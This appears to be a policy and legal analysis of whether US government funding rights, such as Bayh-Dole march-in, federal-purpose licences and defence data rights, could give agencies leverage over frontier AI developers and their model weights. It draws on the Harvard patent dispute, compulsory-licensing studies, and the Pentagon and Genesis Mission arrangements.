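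Mistakes of this kind are probably common. GAO has found that some patents that may cover subject inventions do not disclose federal support, or disclose it incorrectly. During the first Trump administration, regulators removed the time limit on the government's power to reclaim title, so a university can still lose its patent over an old lapse. An administration that wanted to punish one university would have a fair chance of finding a breach, and would not have to look for breaches at other universities.

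The march-in threat had weaker legal support. Only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, and the Commerce Department is not the main funder of Harvard's research. *March-In Rights Revisited*, by the law firm Quarles, observed that no funding agency appeared to have begun proceedings. Tarter Krinsky & Drogin's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* adds that the letter skipped the informal consultation the regulation requires and declared Harvard in breach while still requesting the information needed to determine whether it was.

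Harvard could also have argued that the Constitution entitled it to compensation. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* argues that this claim is stronger if the government takes title than if it only adds licensees, because Harvard would then lose the whole value of the patents. In either case, the government could reply that Harvard had accepted these conditions along with the money. The Supreme Court has never settled whether this constitutional protection covers patents. MBHB thinks it would count in Harvard's favour that the government had singled out one university after decades in which no agency had used these powers.

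A Harvard spokesperson called the letter "yet another retaliatory effort" and said the university was committed to complying with the Act, according to CBS News' *Trump administration threatens to take Harvard's patents*. Groups that generally oppose march-in, such as the Bayh-Dole Coalition, objected as expected. The criticism from Justin Mendoza of UAEM carries more weight because he wants the government to march in on overpriced drugs. He told Higher Ed Dive that the letter looked like an abuse of the Act because it named no product that was overpriced or scarce. Lisa Ouellette, a patent scholar at Stanford, saw a political motive but no legal theory. She also doubted that the letter would punish Harvard much, since many universities make no money from their patents.

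No agency had announced a march-in licence or a transfer of title by late 2026, and neither Harvard nor the administration had said publicly whether or how the review of the university's patents ended. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Legal Bill Hits $210 Million as Fights With Trump Administration Continue* (October 2026) listed the university's open disputes with the administration, including those over research funding, foreign students, admissions records and the treatment of Jewish students. The list did not include the patents. The review may have lapsed, or it may be on hold until the other disputes are settled.

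On 2 November 2026, in a separate dispute, a federal judge dismissed the Justice Department's suit for Harvard's admissions records (Rahman, 2026, *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*). Before suing, the government had to tell Harvard how it had failed to comply and establish that it would not comply voluntarily, but it had not done so. The march-in rules come from a different law but also require consultation first, which suggests that a march-in order based on the August letter alone would have been vulnerable.

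The episode shows that officials can use march-in for political ends without issuing a licence. The procedure protects patent owners against a final order but gives them little protection against a letter. Sending one takes almost no effort, but the recipient must audit its whole portfolio while its licensees wonder who will own the patents next year. Lutnick soon called for half of universities' patent income as well, and said he would write to the University of California next. Zhang (2025), in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*, reports that two people now in senior posts at the commerce and energy departments had earlier proposed using march-in to keep Chinese entities from appropriating federally funded discoveries.

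This matters for control of AI because a government that threatens a university's patents may gain influence over university decisions unrelated to the inventions, even if public access to the results does not improve.

### What forced licences have done elsewhere

The effects of a march-in licence can only be estimated from compulsory licences under other laws, and the clearest cases on price involve drugs. In 2012 India's patent office ordered Bayer to license its cancer drug Nexavar to an Indian company, Natco, for a 6% royalty. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's treatment, and Natco agreed to charge no more than 8,880. Natco already knew how to make the drug, a condition the Fabrazyme petitioners could not meet.

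The effect on later invention is harder to measure, and is the main point in dispute between supporters and opponents of march-in. In *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena studied the largest natural experiment. During the First World War, the United States confiscated patents belonging to German and other enemy owners under the Trading with the Enemy Act. After the war, a new body, the Chemical Foundation, licensed the chemical patents non-exclusively to American firms.

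Moser and Voena divided chemistry into more than 7,000 narrow fields and followed nearly 130,000 patents from 1875 to 1939. In 336 of the fields, American firms had received a licence to at least one enemy patent. Moser and Voena compared how patenting by American inventors changed in those fields and in the others, which removes trends that affected all of chemistry, such as the growth of the industry. Patenting rose by about 20% more in the fields with licences.

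The gain took years to appear, partly because American firms had to learn what the patents left out. Sterling Products, which bought Bayer's American business in 1918, could not work out how to make many of the German company's drugs from the patents alone, and eventually made a deal with Bayer to learn how. The result may also partly reflect selection, since firms presumably asked for licences in fields they already found promising. Several tests for this still showed an increase.

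Forced licensing might still discourage the inventors who lose their exclusivity. Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Petra Moser (2017) tested this in *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, using patents filed in Germany. German invention rose by about 28% more in fields where the United States had licensed German patents than in other fields, plausibly because the new American competition pushed German firms to invent more. This is good evidence that forced licences don't always remove the incentive to invent. But the confiscation was a wartime event that German firms had little reason to expect again, whereas march-in is a permanent condition that investors know about before they invest. If they came to expect its regular use, they might react quite differently, and neither study can test that.

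The other major study covers a single company in electronics and communications, a field closer to AI. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, owner of the Bell telephone system, for shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. A 1956 settlement, known as a consent decree, ended the case and required Bell to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties. Many had uses unrelated to telephones, since Bell Labs had worked on transistors, solar cells and much else.

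Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and colleagues (2020) examined the result in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. They matched the Bell patents with other patents of the same age and technology that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit, then compared how often other companies' later patents cited each group, as a measure of how much new invention built on them. In a 2017 version of the study, they estimated a 17% increase in citations to Bell's patents and traced most of it to young and small companies.

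The whole increase came from outside the telecommunications industry. The free licences had no measurable effect in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell still ran most of the national telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so rivals with all the patents they needed still had hardly any customers. The authors conclude that compulsory licensing works only if the dominant firm can no longer shut competitors out of the product market.

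Both studies count patents or citations, which are evidence of invention but do not directly measure prices or the number of users. Both also concern licences to large collections of patents. A march-in order covers one or a few inventions, so its effect would probably be much smaller unless the patents on them were the only thing keeping competitors out.

### Why a patent licence may do less in AI

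Patents seldom keep competitors out in AI. Google has held a US patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, since 2019. Its rivals built their own models on the design using the paper that Google's researchers had published, and Google is not known to have sued any of them for it. A compulsory licence to the patent would only have permitted what they were already doing. The transformer came from private research, but the same would largely be true of a publicly funded method that had already been published.

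A developer's advantage lies mostly in things a patent licence does not transfer: trained weights, unpublished know-how, data and computing power. Sterling had the legal right to make Bayer's drugs but still needed Bayer's help. The Bell decree required the company to supply licensees with technical information for a reasonable charge, but the march-in provision contains no such requirement. A company that obtained a licence to a frontier developer's training method would still have to assemble the data and chips, work out the details the developer had kept secret, and pay for its own training run.

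The Bell result also suggests that march-in may not loosen a leading developer's hold on the market. Free patents helped newcomers in fields where Bell did not compete, but not where Bell controlled the customers. The same could happen with AI methods if a few companies control the computing power and the main channels to users. Small firms might spread the benefits of a licensed invention by finding new uses for it in robotics or medical imaging, while the same companies kept control of frontier models.

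Patents could matter more for AI hardware. Competitors can take apart and study chips and cooling systems, and companies patent heavily in chip design, manufacturing processes and cooling. A publicly funded patent on essential hardware that a second manufacturer was ready to produce would come closest to the conditions under which forced licences have worked in medicine.

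## How much public research money is in frontier AI?

A funding condition binds only those who take the funder's money, so its reach over frontier AI depends on what public money has paid for and under what kind of agreement. Governments have supported the field through research grants (mostly to universities), direct awards to today's leading developers, and in-kind support such as supercomputer time, land and data.

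### Grants behind today's methods

Nearly all current AI models learn by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each number in a neural network contributed to an error and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in a 1986 *Nature* article, in which they acknowledged funding from the US Office of Naval Research and the private System Development Foundation.

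The US Air Force paid for some of the early work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of worked examples. In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson, of the University of Massachusetts, described a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. One part chose which way to push the cart, and another learned to predict how well things were going. If a push turned out better than predicted, the program became more likely to repeat it. OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT on human ratings with a method that has the same two parts.

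Neither grant has a patent in force that an agency could march in on. March-in produces a licence, which is useful only while a patent stops people from using the invention. Under US law, researchers must apply for a patent within a year of publication. Any patent that either group had obtained would have expired by the mid-2000s, because US patents then lasted 17 years from grant. GAO notes that an invention enters the public domain when its patent expires, so anyone can use it without a licence.

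Attention lets a language model weigh how relevant each earlier word is to the next one. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it for machine translation in 2014, with support from Canadian public research agencies. The Bayh-Dole Act covers only US federal funding, so no US agency would have had march-in rights over their method even if they had patented it.

Some later federal grants have probably produced patents that are still in force. GAO counted 13,720 federally supported computing patents from applications filed in 2000 or later, and most of those filed before late 2006 have now expired. The rest may include methods that frontier developers use, but the developers' secrecy makes this hard to check. GAO also cautions that the number of patents in a field may not reflect how often companies license them and build them into products.

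Nobody can reliably total the public money behind frontier AI. US federal agencies committed about $102 billion to basic and applied research in fiscal year 2023, including about $42 billion for universities, but those figures cover every subject. Some useful work also came from outside computer science. Rumelhart was a psychologist, so a search limited to old computer science grants might miss the Navy's funding of his work.

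AI companies built their products on methods that taxpayers helped pay for, so the complaint that the public pays twice applies to them too. The companies can reply that anyone was free to use the same published methods. Whichever side is right, a funder cannot add a condition to a grant that ended 40 years ago, so the argument can only justify something new, such as a tax or a condition on future grants.

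### What the Pentagon pays

The largest direct awards to frontier developers came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in the summer of 2025, to OpenAI in June and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. CDAO (2025) capped each award at $200 million and said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", systems that carry out multi-step tasks, for military and office use. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept sued to obtain. All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information, including data, so the companies learn about military needs as well as earning money.

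The instrument was a fixed-amount "prototype other transaction". The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, used this term in an official notice of OpenAI's award. Anthropic described its own agreement the same way, and HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, has a matching notice for Google. The CDAO announcement mentions only a contract award for xAI, though the company agreed to the same kind of prototype work.

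The awards are other transactions, so the Bayh-Dole terms do not apply automatically, and the Pentagon has only the intellectual property rights it negotiated. The companies have a reason to accept a small prototype award, since a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition.

The awards count as research money because the Pentagon funded them from its research, development, test and evaluation budget. But the money pays for adapting finished models to military work, so the government has a weak claim to the models themselves, as it did to remdesivir.

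The $200 million is the most the Pentagon may pay. At the time of the award, it legally committed only $1,999,998 to each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At the end of March 2026, nine months into OpenAI's agreement, HigherGov still listed a total of about $2.0 million for the company. The only changes to the terms were an extra year, to June 2027, and a one-dollar increase in the potential value. HigherGov also lists $2.0 million for Anthropic, but that entry was last updated in August 2025, so it would not include any later payments. The Pentagon may also have paid the companies more under separate contracts, such as the one for using OpenAI's models on classified networks.

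To give a sense of scale, the table compares the Pentagon award with Anthropic's accounts. The company's figures come from its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Anthropic's figures | Amount | $200 million ceiling as a share | $2 million on record as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 14% | 0.14% |
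| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 1.2% | 0.012% |
| Operating expenses, third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $895.4 billion | 0.02% | 0.0002% |

Anthropic's revenue for one quarter was 85 times the $200 million ceiling of its two-year agreement with the Pentagon. If the Pentagon paid the whole ceiling in equal quarterly instalments, each would be about 0.15% of that revenue. The $2 million on record equals about 16 minutes of revenue at the same rate.

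The first row of the table shows how quickly a funder's bargaining power can shrink. When Anthropic signed in July 2025, the contract ceiling equalled about a seventh of its revenue for that quarter. A year later, the same sum was a little over a hundredth of quarterly revenue. A government that wants strong conditions in return for funding would do much better to ask for them while a developer is small, although it would then have to guess which small developers will matter.

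Anthropic kept growing as it lost the Pentagon's business. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, after a public dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models. The company's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter that ended in September. Withholding research money of this size puts little pressure on a developer, though a government has many other ways to apply pressure.

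### The Genesis Mission

Much of the support in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's main AI programme, goes from the companies to the government. President Trump launched the mission in November 2025 with an executive order directing the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into a single platform for research with AI. According to *A National AI Platform Takes Shape* (Szewczyk and Mechling 2025), the department will use the platform to train scientific models, run simulations and share selected data under controlled access.

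On 18 December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. They included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the same four companies that had signed with the Pentagon, along with cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services and chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) states that the signatories had expressed interest in the mission or already had projects with the department and its laboratories. A memorandum of understanding normally records an intention to work together and provides no funding.

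In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, which includes the department's 17 national laboratories, five nuclear security sites and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations. The consortium is run by TechWerx, an intermediary that the research institute RTI International operates for the department.

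The commitments consist of computing resources and credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. Their worth is hard to judge because the department gave only one total for everything. A cloud credit costs the provider less than its face value, especially if the computers would otherwise stand idle. Google contributed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models), according to *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026).

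The department also spends public money on the mission, but little of it appears to go to frontier developers. In March 2026 it opened a $293 million call for research proposals on subjects such as nuclear energy, materials and the power grid, offering $500,000 to $750,000 for nine-month projects and $6 million to $15 million for three-year ones. Host reports that companies led only 19 of the 278 projects the department selected in the first round. The company projects he names are about power grids, computer chips and batteries.

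The commitments from Genesis partners roughly equal the four Pentagon ceilings combined, which also total $800 million. The comparison is inexact because many of the Genesis partners are not AI developers, and the department has spent a good deal on the mission beyond this one call. Still, the Pentagon had recorded only about $2 million for each of the three companies whose records are available, so the companies' commitments to the government look considerably larger than the government's research payments to them.

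### Who sets the terms when companies give?

A researcher who wants a federal grant has to accept the agency's conditions, but in the Genesis Mission the department is asking for something the companies own, so the companies can set conditions too. A company can limit its credits to its own cloud, apply its usual rules on what users may do with a model, or let the offer expire.

Bayh-Dole rights also depend on what federal money funded. If Google gives a laboratory free use of its Gemini models, the government gains no rights over Gemini because it has not funded any research at Google. If a laboratory scientist then uses Gemini to design a new battery material, the government would normally have rights over the material because federal money funded the scientist's work. The public can therefore benefit from the discoveries without having any control over the model used to make them.

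Companies have commercial reasons to be generous. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, told Host that "there is an opportunity cost, and then the revenue will flow". Thoughtworks was not part of the mission but hoped to join, so he was describing the appeal of the arrangement rather than its results. As with a free trial, a laboratory that has built its experiments around one company's model would find it hard to switch when the credits run out, and the department might then have to accept that company's prices.

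The Department of Energy does have things to bargain with, above all its data. Its laboratories hold decades of experimental results, and one Genesis project aims to digitise eight decades of nuclear research. No company can buy these records elsewhere. Access to them might be worth far more to a developer than a research award, so the department could reasonably ask for something in return, such as guaranteed prices for public researchers. In March 2026, department slides listed drafting intellectual property language for "lightweight agreements" with industry among one team's tasks.

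### Shared supercomputers and public land

The same slides list three supercomputers that the department is building with companies. AMD is the partner for Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Oracle and Nvidia are the partners for Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Traditionally, the department bought a machine and gave scientists time on it based on a review of their proposals. When the department announced the AMD partnership in October 2025, an official told Reuters that the government would host the machines, the companies would provide the equipment and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power.

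Public researchers can get much larger machines this way than the department's budget alone would buy, but they must share them. The value of the deal to the public depends on how the partners divide the time, who has priority when demand is high and what the companies may do with their share. The slides list the partners but not how they divide the time. If a company could train its commercial models on its share, the site and the power connection would amount to public support for a frontier developer, even though no money had changed hands.

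In July 2026 Argonne asked industry and universities for ideas on a larger project, a national AI supercomputing centre with 100,000 graphics chips (the processors that do most AI computing). Nvidia had agreed to supply chips as the first partner.

Land is another form of in-kind support. In July 2025 the Energy Department selected four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private companies could build AI data centres and power plants. The government can write conditions into a lease, and developers may accept them more readily than conditions on a research award because suitable sites with enough electricity are scarce. Lease conditions could cover things that patent rights do not, such as reserving part of the computing power for public research. But like other in-kind support, a lease gives the government rights over the model only if the parties agree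 to include them.

### Where the state supplies the chips

Some Indian AI developers depend on the state for computing power. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion at the time). Much of the money subsidises access to chips that private companies operate. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a large language model for Indian languages, and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months.

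Sarvam could not easily have paid for that computing power itself, so the government could ask for terms before training began. This gave it a much stronger position than the Pentagon had with companies that already owned finished models. The government could also choose the model's purpose, which no American agency has done with a frontier model through research funding.

The size of the budget limits how far other countries could copy this. India's five-year programme has a budget of about 7% of what Anthropic spent on its operations in the third quarter of 2026. Sarvam's models are also well behind the frontier. A state with this budget can set terms for developers that depend on its support, but would have to spend many times more before the developers of the strongest models needed it.

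## Would these rights reach a frontier model's weights?

Federal rights over research results would probably not reach a frontier model's weights if public money paid only for earlier research. The Bayh-Dole Act gives the government rights over inventions, and weights are a file of numbers that most leading American developers keep secret. The rules on copyright and data in federal grants and defence contracts are more likely to cover weights, but mainly when the award covers the training run. No US court is known to have applied any of these rights to weights, so this assessment relies on the wording of the rules and on cases about other technologies.

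### What an agency would have to show under Bayh-Dole

An agency could march in over a frontier model only if it had a funding agreement covered by the Bayh-Dole Act. The Act covers contracts, grants and cooperative agreements for "experimental, developmental, or research work", and subcontracts under them. It sets no minimum for the government's share of the funding. An agency that buys access to a finished model has not funded research, so it gains no Bayh-Dole rights over the model.

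Most other transactions, including the Pentagon's 2025 awards to frontier developers, fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act. However, some flexible Pentagon research agreements are legally cooperative agreements and carry the Act's terms. Companies normally use the Energy Department's supercomputers under a separate user agreement. A company that pays the full cost of its time can usually keep its results private and own its inventions.

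The agency would next have to identify a subject invention, meaning one that the recipient conceived or first made to work under the agreement. GAO notes that this can take intensive fact-finding. Officials may have to compare publications that acknowledge the grant with the patent, or check whether a named inventor worked on the funded project. Tracing an invention to the funded work would be hard at an AI company where the same people move between public and private projects every week.

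The Bayh-Dole regulations help the company here. A recipient may run a private project alongside a closely related federal one and keep the private project's inventions free of federal rights, as long as the private project falls outside the planned federal work and does not detract from it. The regulations give the example of a federal project that expands scientific understanding and an industry project that turns the new knowledge into usable technology. A grant for research on training methods, followed by a privately funded training run, closely fits that example.

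The words "first made to work" favour the government, because a method that a company thought of before the award is still a subject invention if the company first got it working during the funded project. Filing a patent application before the award does not change this, because the test under the Act is when the invention first actually worked.

An invention can also fall outside the Act because of who owns it. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the Supreme Court held that rights in an invention belong first to the inventor, and that Bayh-Dole does not automatically transfer them to the university. A Stanford researcher had signed his rights over to a company whose laboratory he visited, and the university lost its claim to exclusive ownership. Regulators have since required recipients to obtain written assignments from their employees. The case still matters for AI, where some professors also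 work for companies.

### Patents on methods and patents on weights

A march-in licence is useful only if a patent is in force. Training methods can be patented, though US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data was not patentable. The same year, a Patent Office panel ruled that a Google DeepMind method for training a model on new tasks without losing its earlier abilities was the kind of technical improvement that patent law can protect. A real advance in training therefore has a fair chance of getting a patent.

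Weights are much less likely to be patentable. The appeals court that hears patent cases held in *Digitech* (2014) that a collection of data with no physical form falls outside the categories of patentable inventions. A developer might instead claim a computer that stores particular weights, but it would have to describe the weights publicly, so a company that wants to keep them secret would have little reason to apply.

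The Act's disclosure and patenting rules also prevent a recipient from keeping title to a funded method while keeping it secret. In 2004 an appeals court upheld the Army's decision to take title to an invention from Campbell Plastics, a small contractor that had failed to disclose it properly while developing a military mask. Unlike march-in, the government's power to take title for a missed disclosure therefore has court support.

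### Would a patent licence be enough?

Among drugs, publicly funded patents seldom cover a whole product. GAO describes three studies that counted drugs with patents disclosing federal support. The broadest, of 883 drugs approved from 1985 to 2022, found that 68 (8%) had at least one such patent and only 18 were covered entirely by such patents.

The study assumed that march-in could lower a price to the generic level only if all of a drug's unexpired patents came under Bayh-Dole. On that assumption, 50 of the 68 drugs would have kept their protection through other patents. Researchers at the health department, who looked only at patents still in force, reached a similar result. They found 39 drugs, sold as 63 products, with at least one federally supported patent, and only 13 of those products had no other patents.

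These counts may overstate march-in's reach, since a patent can disclose federal support without covering a subject invention. They may also miss drugs whose owners failed to disclose the support. Either way, most drugs invented with the help of public money also have private patents, and march-in does not apply to those.

A frontier model combines many more methods than a typical drug has patents, which GAO cites as an average of 3.5 in 2005. Public money is very unlikely to have paid for every patented method in a leading model. But private patents are probably a smaller obstacle in AI than the secrets, data and computing power that a march-in licence does not transfer. The drug studies are therefore good evidence that a licence to one part of a product may be useless on its own, but they are little help in identifying which other parts an AI company would need.

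A patent on a training method also gives weak protection against training done abroad. US patent law restricts imports of goods made abroad with a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the appeals court held that this covers only physical goods, not information. A competitor could probably use the method abroad, where the owner might have no patent, and then sell Americans access to the resulting model, so it would have little need for a compulsory licence.

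### Secrecy and copyright

A developer can sell access to a closed model for years without giving customers the weights, and a march-in order would not make the developer hand them over.

Copyright is arguably a better fit for weights than patents because it protects code. US law defines a computer program as a set of "statements or instructions" used to bring about a result in a computer. Developers can argue that weights fit this definition, and that people made the creative choices about the data and the design of the training run. The main objection is that a training program calculated the numbers and nobody chose them. In 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work needs a human author.

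The objection seems to be the stronger argument when applied to the numbers themselves, but that case concerned a picture that its owner credited entirely to a machine. A court might see more human authorship in a model that a team spent months designing. The question matters for public funding because the government's main right over grant-funded software depends on copyright.

### The federal-purpose licence

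Federal grants have carried a licence over copyrightable works since 1976. Under eCFR's *Intangible property*, the recipient may own the copyright in a work that it develops under an award, but the agency may copy, publish or use the work "for Federal purposes" without paying, and can let others do so too. The recipient cannot revoke this licence, but may still license the work to anyone else. The agency can use the licence without proving any of the march-in grounds or following the march-in procedure.

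The recipient cannot remove the licence by selling the work. Authors Alliance's *Legal Pathways to Open Access no. 1* explains that the licence takes priority over later transfers of copyright. If a university wrote training software under a grant and sold the copyright to an AI company, the government would keep its right to use that software. The licence would not cover improvements that the company later made with its own money.

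The regulation does not define a federal purpose. Agencies have relied on the licence mainly to make journal articles public, according to *2026 OMB Proposed Updates to 2 CFR Part 200* (2026) by SPARC, a library group that campaigns for open access. The current text expressly lets an agency require recipients to put works in a public repository. It is not limited to articles, so an agency could try to apply it to funded code. People could then read the code, but a company might still need the owner's permission to sell a product containing it.

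The licence looks likely to remain in the grant rules after this year's rewrite. The White House Office of Management and Budget and 41 other agencies proposed the rewrite on 29 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). SPARC opposes much of the proposal but reports that it leaves the licence unchanged, and found nothing in it that would alter the terms of existing grants.

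Congress has barred the budget office from finalising the rewrite before 11 December 2026. NCUIH, which represents urban Indian health organisations, dates the law to 2 September in *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December* (2026). According to the University of Michigan, the rewrite would also give agencies more discretion to end awards. That could strengthen an agency's position in a dispute over a funded model, even if the licence stayed the same.

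The licence covers only works "subject to copyright", so it does not apply to weights if copyright does not protect them. But then the developer could not use copyright to stop the agency or anyone else from copying them. The practical question would be whether the agency could obtain the weights file.

Another paragraph of the regulation might help the agency. It gives the government a right to "obtain, reproduce, publish, or otherwise use the data produced under a Federal award" and to let others use the data for federal purposes. The right to "obtain" the data gives the government a claim to the material itself, which no march-in licence does.

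The paragraph does not define "data". Weights are recorded numbers that an experiment produced, so they fit the ordinary meaning of the word. The regulation does exclude trade secrets and commercial information from "research data", as a developer would point out, but it defines that term in a separate paragraph about requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The government has the better argument on the text, although the drafters were probably thinking of laboratory measurements, not a product worth billions of dollars.

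The regulation may also restrict what the developer does with its own model. A recipient must use intangible property acquired under an award for the originally authorised purpose, and needs approval to encumber it, for example by pledging it as security for a loan. Whether this applies to weights the recipient creates is another open question. If it did, the agency would have some control over the model as well as a right to use it.

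These rules mainly cover grants to universities, other nonprofits and state or local governments. Agencies can choose to apply them to companies, so an AI developer would need to check its award to see whether they apply. The eCFR's *Intangible Property* rules for Defense Department grants apply the same copyright licence through the award terms.

### What the Pentagon gets under a research contract

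Defence contracts use different rules, based mainly on who paid for development. The table sets out the standard rights in *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), a Defense Department contract clause, and in the related rules on software.

| Right | What triggers it | Who may use the material |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Government money paid for all of the development, or the contract required the study or test that produced the data | The government and anyone it authorises, for any purpose |
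| Government-purpose | Government and private money both paid for the development | The government and its contractors, but not for commercial purposes; the right normally becomes unlimited after five years |
| Limited | Private money paid for all of the development of an item described by technical data | Government staff, with exceptions such as emergency repairs and certain support contractors |
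| Restricted | Private money paid for all of the development of non-commercial software | The government, normally on one computer at a time, with a few exceptions |
| Commercial licence | The software is a commercial product | The government, on the seller's usual terms unless these conflict with federal law or do not meet its needs |

Government-purpose rights let the Pentagon give the material to the developer's competitors to bid for or carry out government work, provided they accept limits on using and disclosing it. The five years start when the parties sign the contract, though they can agree on a different period. Five years is a long time in AI. A model from December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would have little commercial value now.

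Even a small government payment can count as mixed funding, because the clause sets no minimum share. But the parties should decide who paid for what at the "lowest practicable level", so paying for one part of a system does not automatically give the Pentagon rights over the rest. A company's own research also counts as privately funded if the company charges the cost to general overheads, even though the government may reimburse some of those overheads.

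This division works better for aircraft parts than for a model. Suppose the Pentagon pays a company to fine-tune, or further train, its existing model for a military task. The original weights count as private work, but fine-tuning may change every number in the file. The parties could separate their rights much more easily if the extra training produced a small add-on file and left the original weights unchanged.

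It is also unclear whether weights fall under the clause's rules for software or its rules for technical data. The clause defines software to include formulae and related material that would let someone recreate a program, which could describe weights. But the definition excludes databases, which the clause defines as collections of data "recorded in a form capable of being processed by a computer". Weights could fit that description too, which would make them technical data.

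The classification matters most for commercial models. The Pentagon generally buys commercial software under the seller's usual licence, which for a frontier model may provide internet access but no copy of the weights. For technical data, the ordinary clause applies to any part of a commercial product that the government helped develop. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a separate clause for AI systems.

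The government may have rights in the weights without possessing them if the contract does not require the developer to hand them over. Some defence contracts let the Pentagon order data or software that the contractor generated under the contract for up to three years after the Pentagon accepts the work. An agency that expects to need the weights would do better to list them in the contract as a required deliverable.

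A developer that delivers data to the government must list any data it wants to restrict and mark them with an approved notice. If the notice is missing, the government may presume that it has unlimited rights in the data, although the developer can ask to correct an accidental omission.

The parties can also negotiate a special licence. Under *Government rights*, the Pentagon may accept less than its standard rights, but never less than limited rights for technical data. The guidance generally advises officials to seek additional rights only if they need to share the data outside government, or expect competition to save more than the rights would cost. These tests are sensible for spare parts, but they leave out the possibility that the government might want control over a model for safety reasons.

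### Setting different terms in advance

Bayh-Dole also lets an agency restrict or remove a recipient's right to keep title to inventions before the research starts, if it determines that "exceptional circumstances" mean this would better serve the Act's objectives. The agency must justify the decision in writing and send a copy to the Commerce Department, and the recipient can appeal.

Agencies have used this power, unlike march-in. The National Cancer Institute has used it for trials of experimental drugs, to let the company supplying a drug get rights in inventions that outside researchers make with it. The Energy Department used it for research on LED lighting, requiring recipients to offer non-exclusive licences to members of an industry alliance. In 2021 the department issued a broad determination to strengthen its domestic manufacturing terms, which in some agreements include the power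 to demand title to inventions.

The lighting programme is the closest precedent for AI. An agency could fund work on training methods on the condition that the recipient license any resulting patents to all American developers on reasonable terms. The recipient would know the terms before accepting the money, and the agency would not need to prove a march-in ground years later. But the agency could not use the determination to demand the weights of a later, privately funded model, because it covers only title to subject inventions.

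Large companies are not exempt. The Pentagon's contracting rules, *Patents, Data, and Copyrights*, provide a standard patent clause for research contracts with large businesses and an alternative clause that officials can use in specified situations.

### A $40 million grant and a $2 billion model

Suppose an AI developer receives a $40 million federal grant, under the ordinary grant rules, to invent a better way of training models. It patents the method it invents, then spends $2 billion of its own money using that method to train a frontier model.

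In a second case, the award covers the training run as well as the research, but the developer still pays the $2 billion and the government's share of the total remains about 2%. The table compares the results of the two cases. Its row on defence terms assumes a cost-sharing research contract instead of a grant.

| Instrument | The award covers only the method | The award also covers the training run | What no court has decided |
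|---|---|---|---|
| Government use licence | Free government use of the method | Also free use of any invention first made to work in the run | Whether weights could ever be an invention |
| March-in | A possible licence to the method for a competitor | A possible licence to those other inventions too | What the four march-in grounds mean in practice |
| Federal-purpose licence | The code written under the grant | Also the weights, if they have copyright | Whether weights have copyright, and how far federal purposes extend |
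| Right to obtain data | Test results, and probably any small models trained under the grant | Probably the frontier model's weights | Whether weights are data under the grant rules |
| Defence contract terms | Unlimited rights in the data and non-commercial code for the method | Government-purpose rights in the weights for five years, then unlimited rights | Whether weights are software or technical data, and whether the commercial rules apply |
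| Exceptional circumstances | Any special patent terms set for the method | The same for inventions made in the run | Whether an agency could justify such terms for AI |

If the award covers only the method, the government can use the method but cannot run the finished model. Its own scientists and contractors working for it could train models with the method without paying a royalty, but they would still have to find the data and pay for the computing power. A competitor with a march-in licence would also need the data and computing power, and would probably owe the developer a royalty.

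Defence contract terms would go further than march-in. The Pentagon could give the funded code and technical descriptions to a rival, even for commercial use, without a hearing. The rival would have no claim to the $2 billion model, and it might still need a licence to the patent because rights in data do not include patent rights.

If the award covers the training run, even a small federal contribution can give the government extensive rights, because neither Bayh-Dole nor the federal-purpose licence depends on the government's share of the cost. The scope of work in the agreement would matter far more than the $40 million. A funder that wanted access to a model would get more from a modest contribution to the training run than from a much larger grant for the earlier research.

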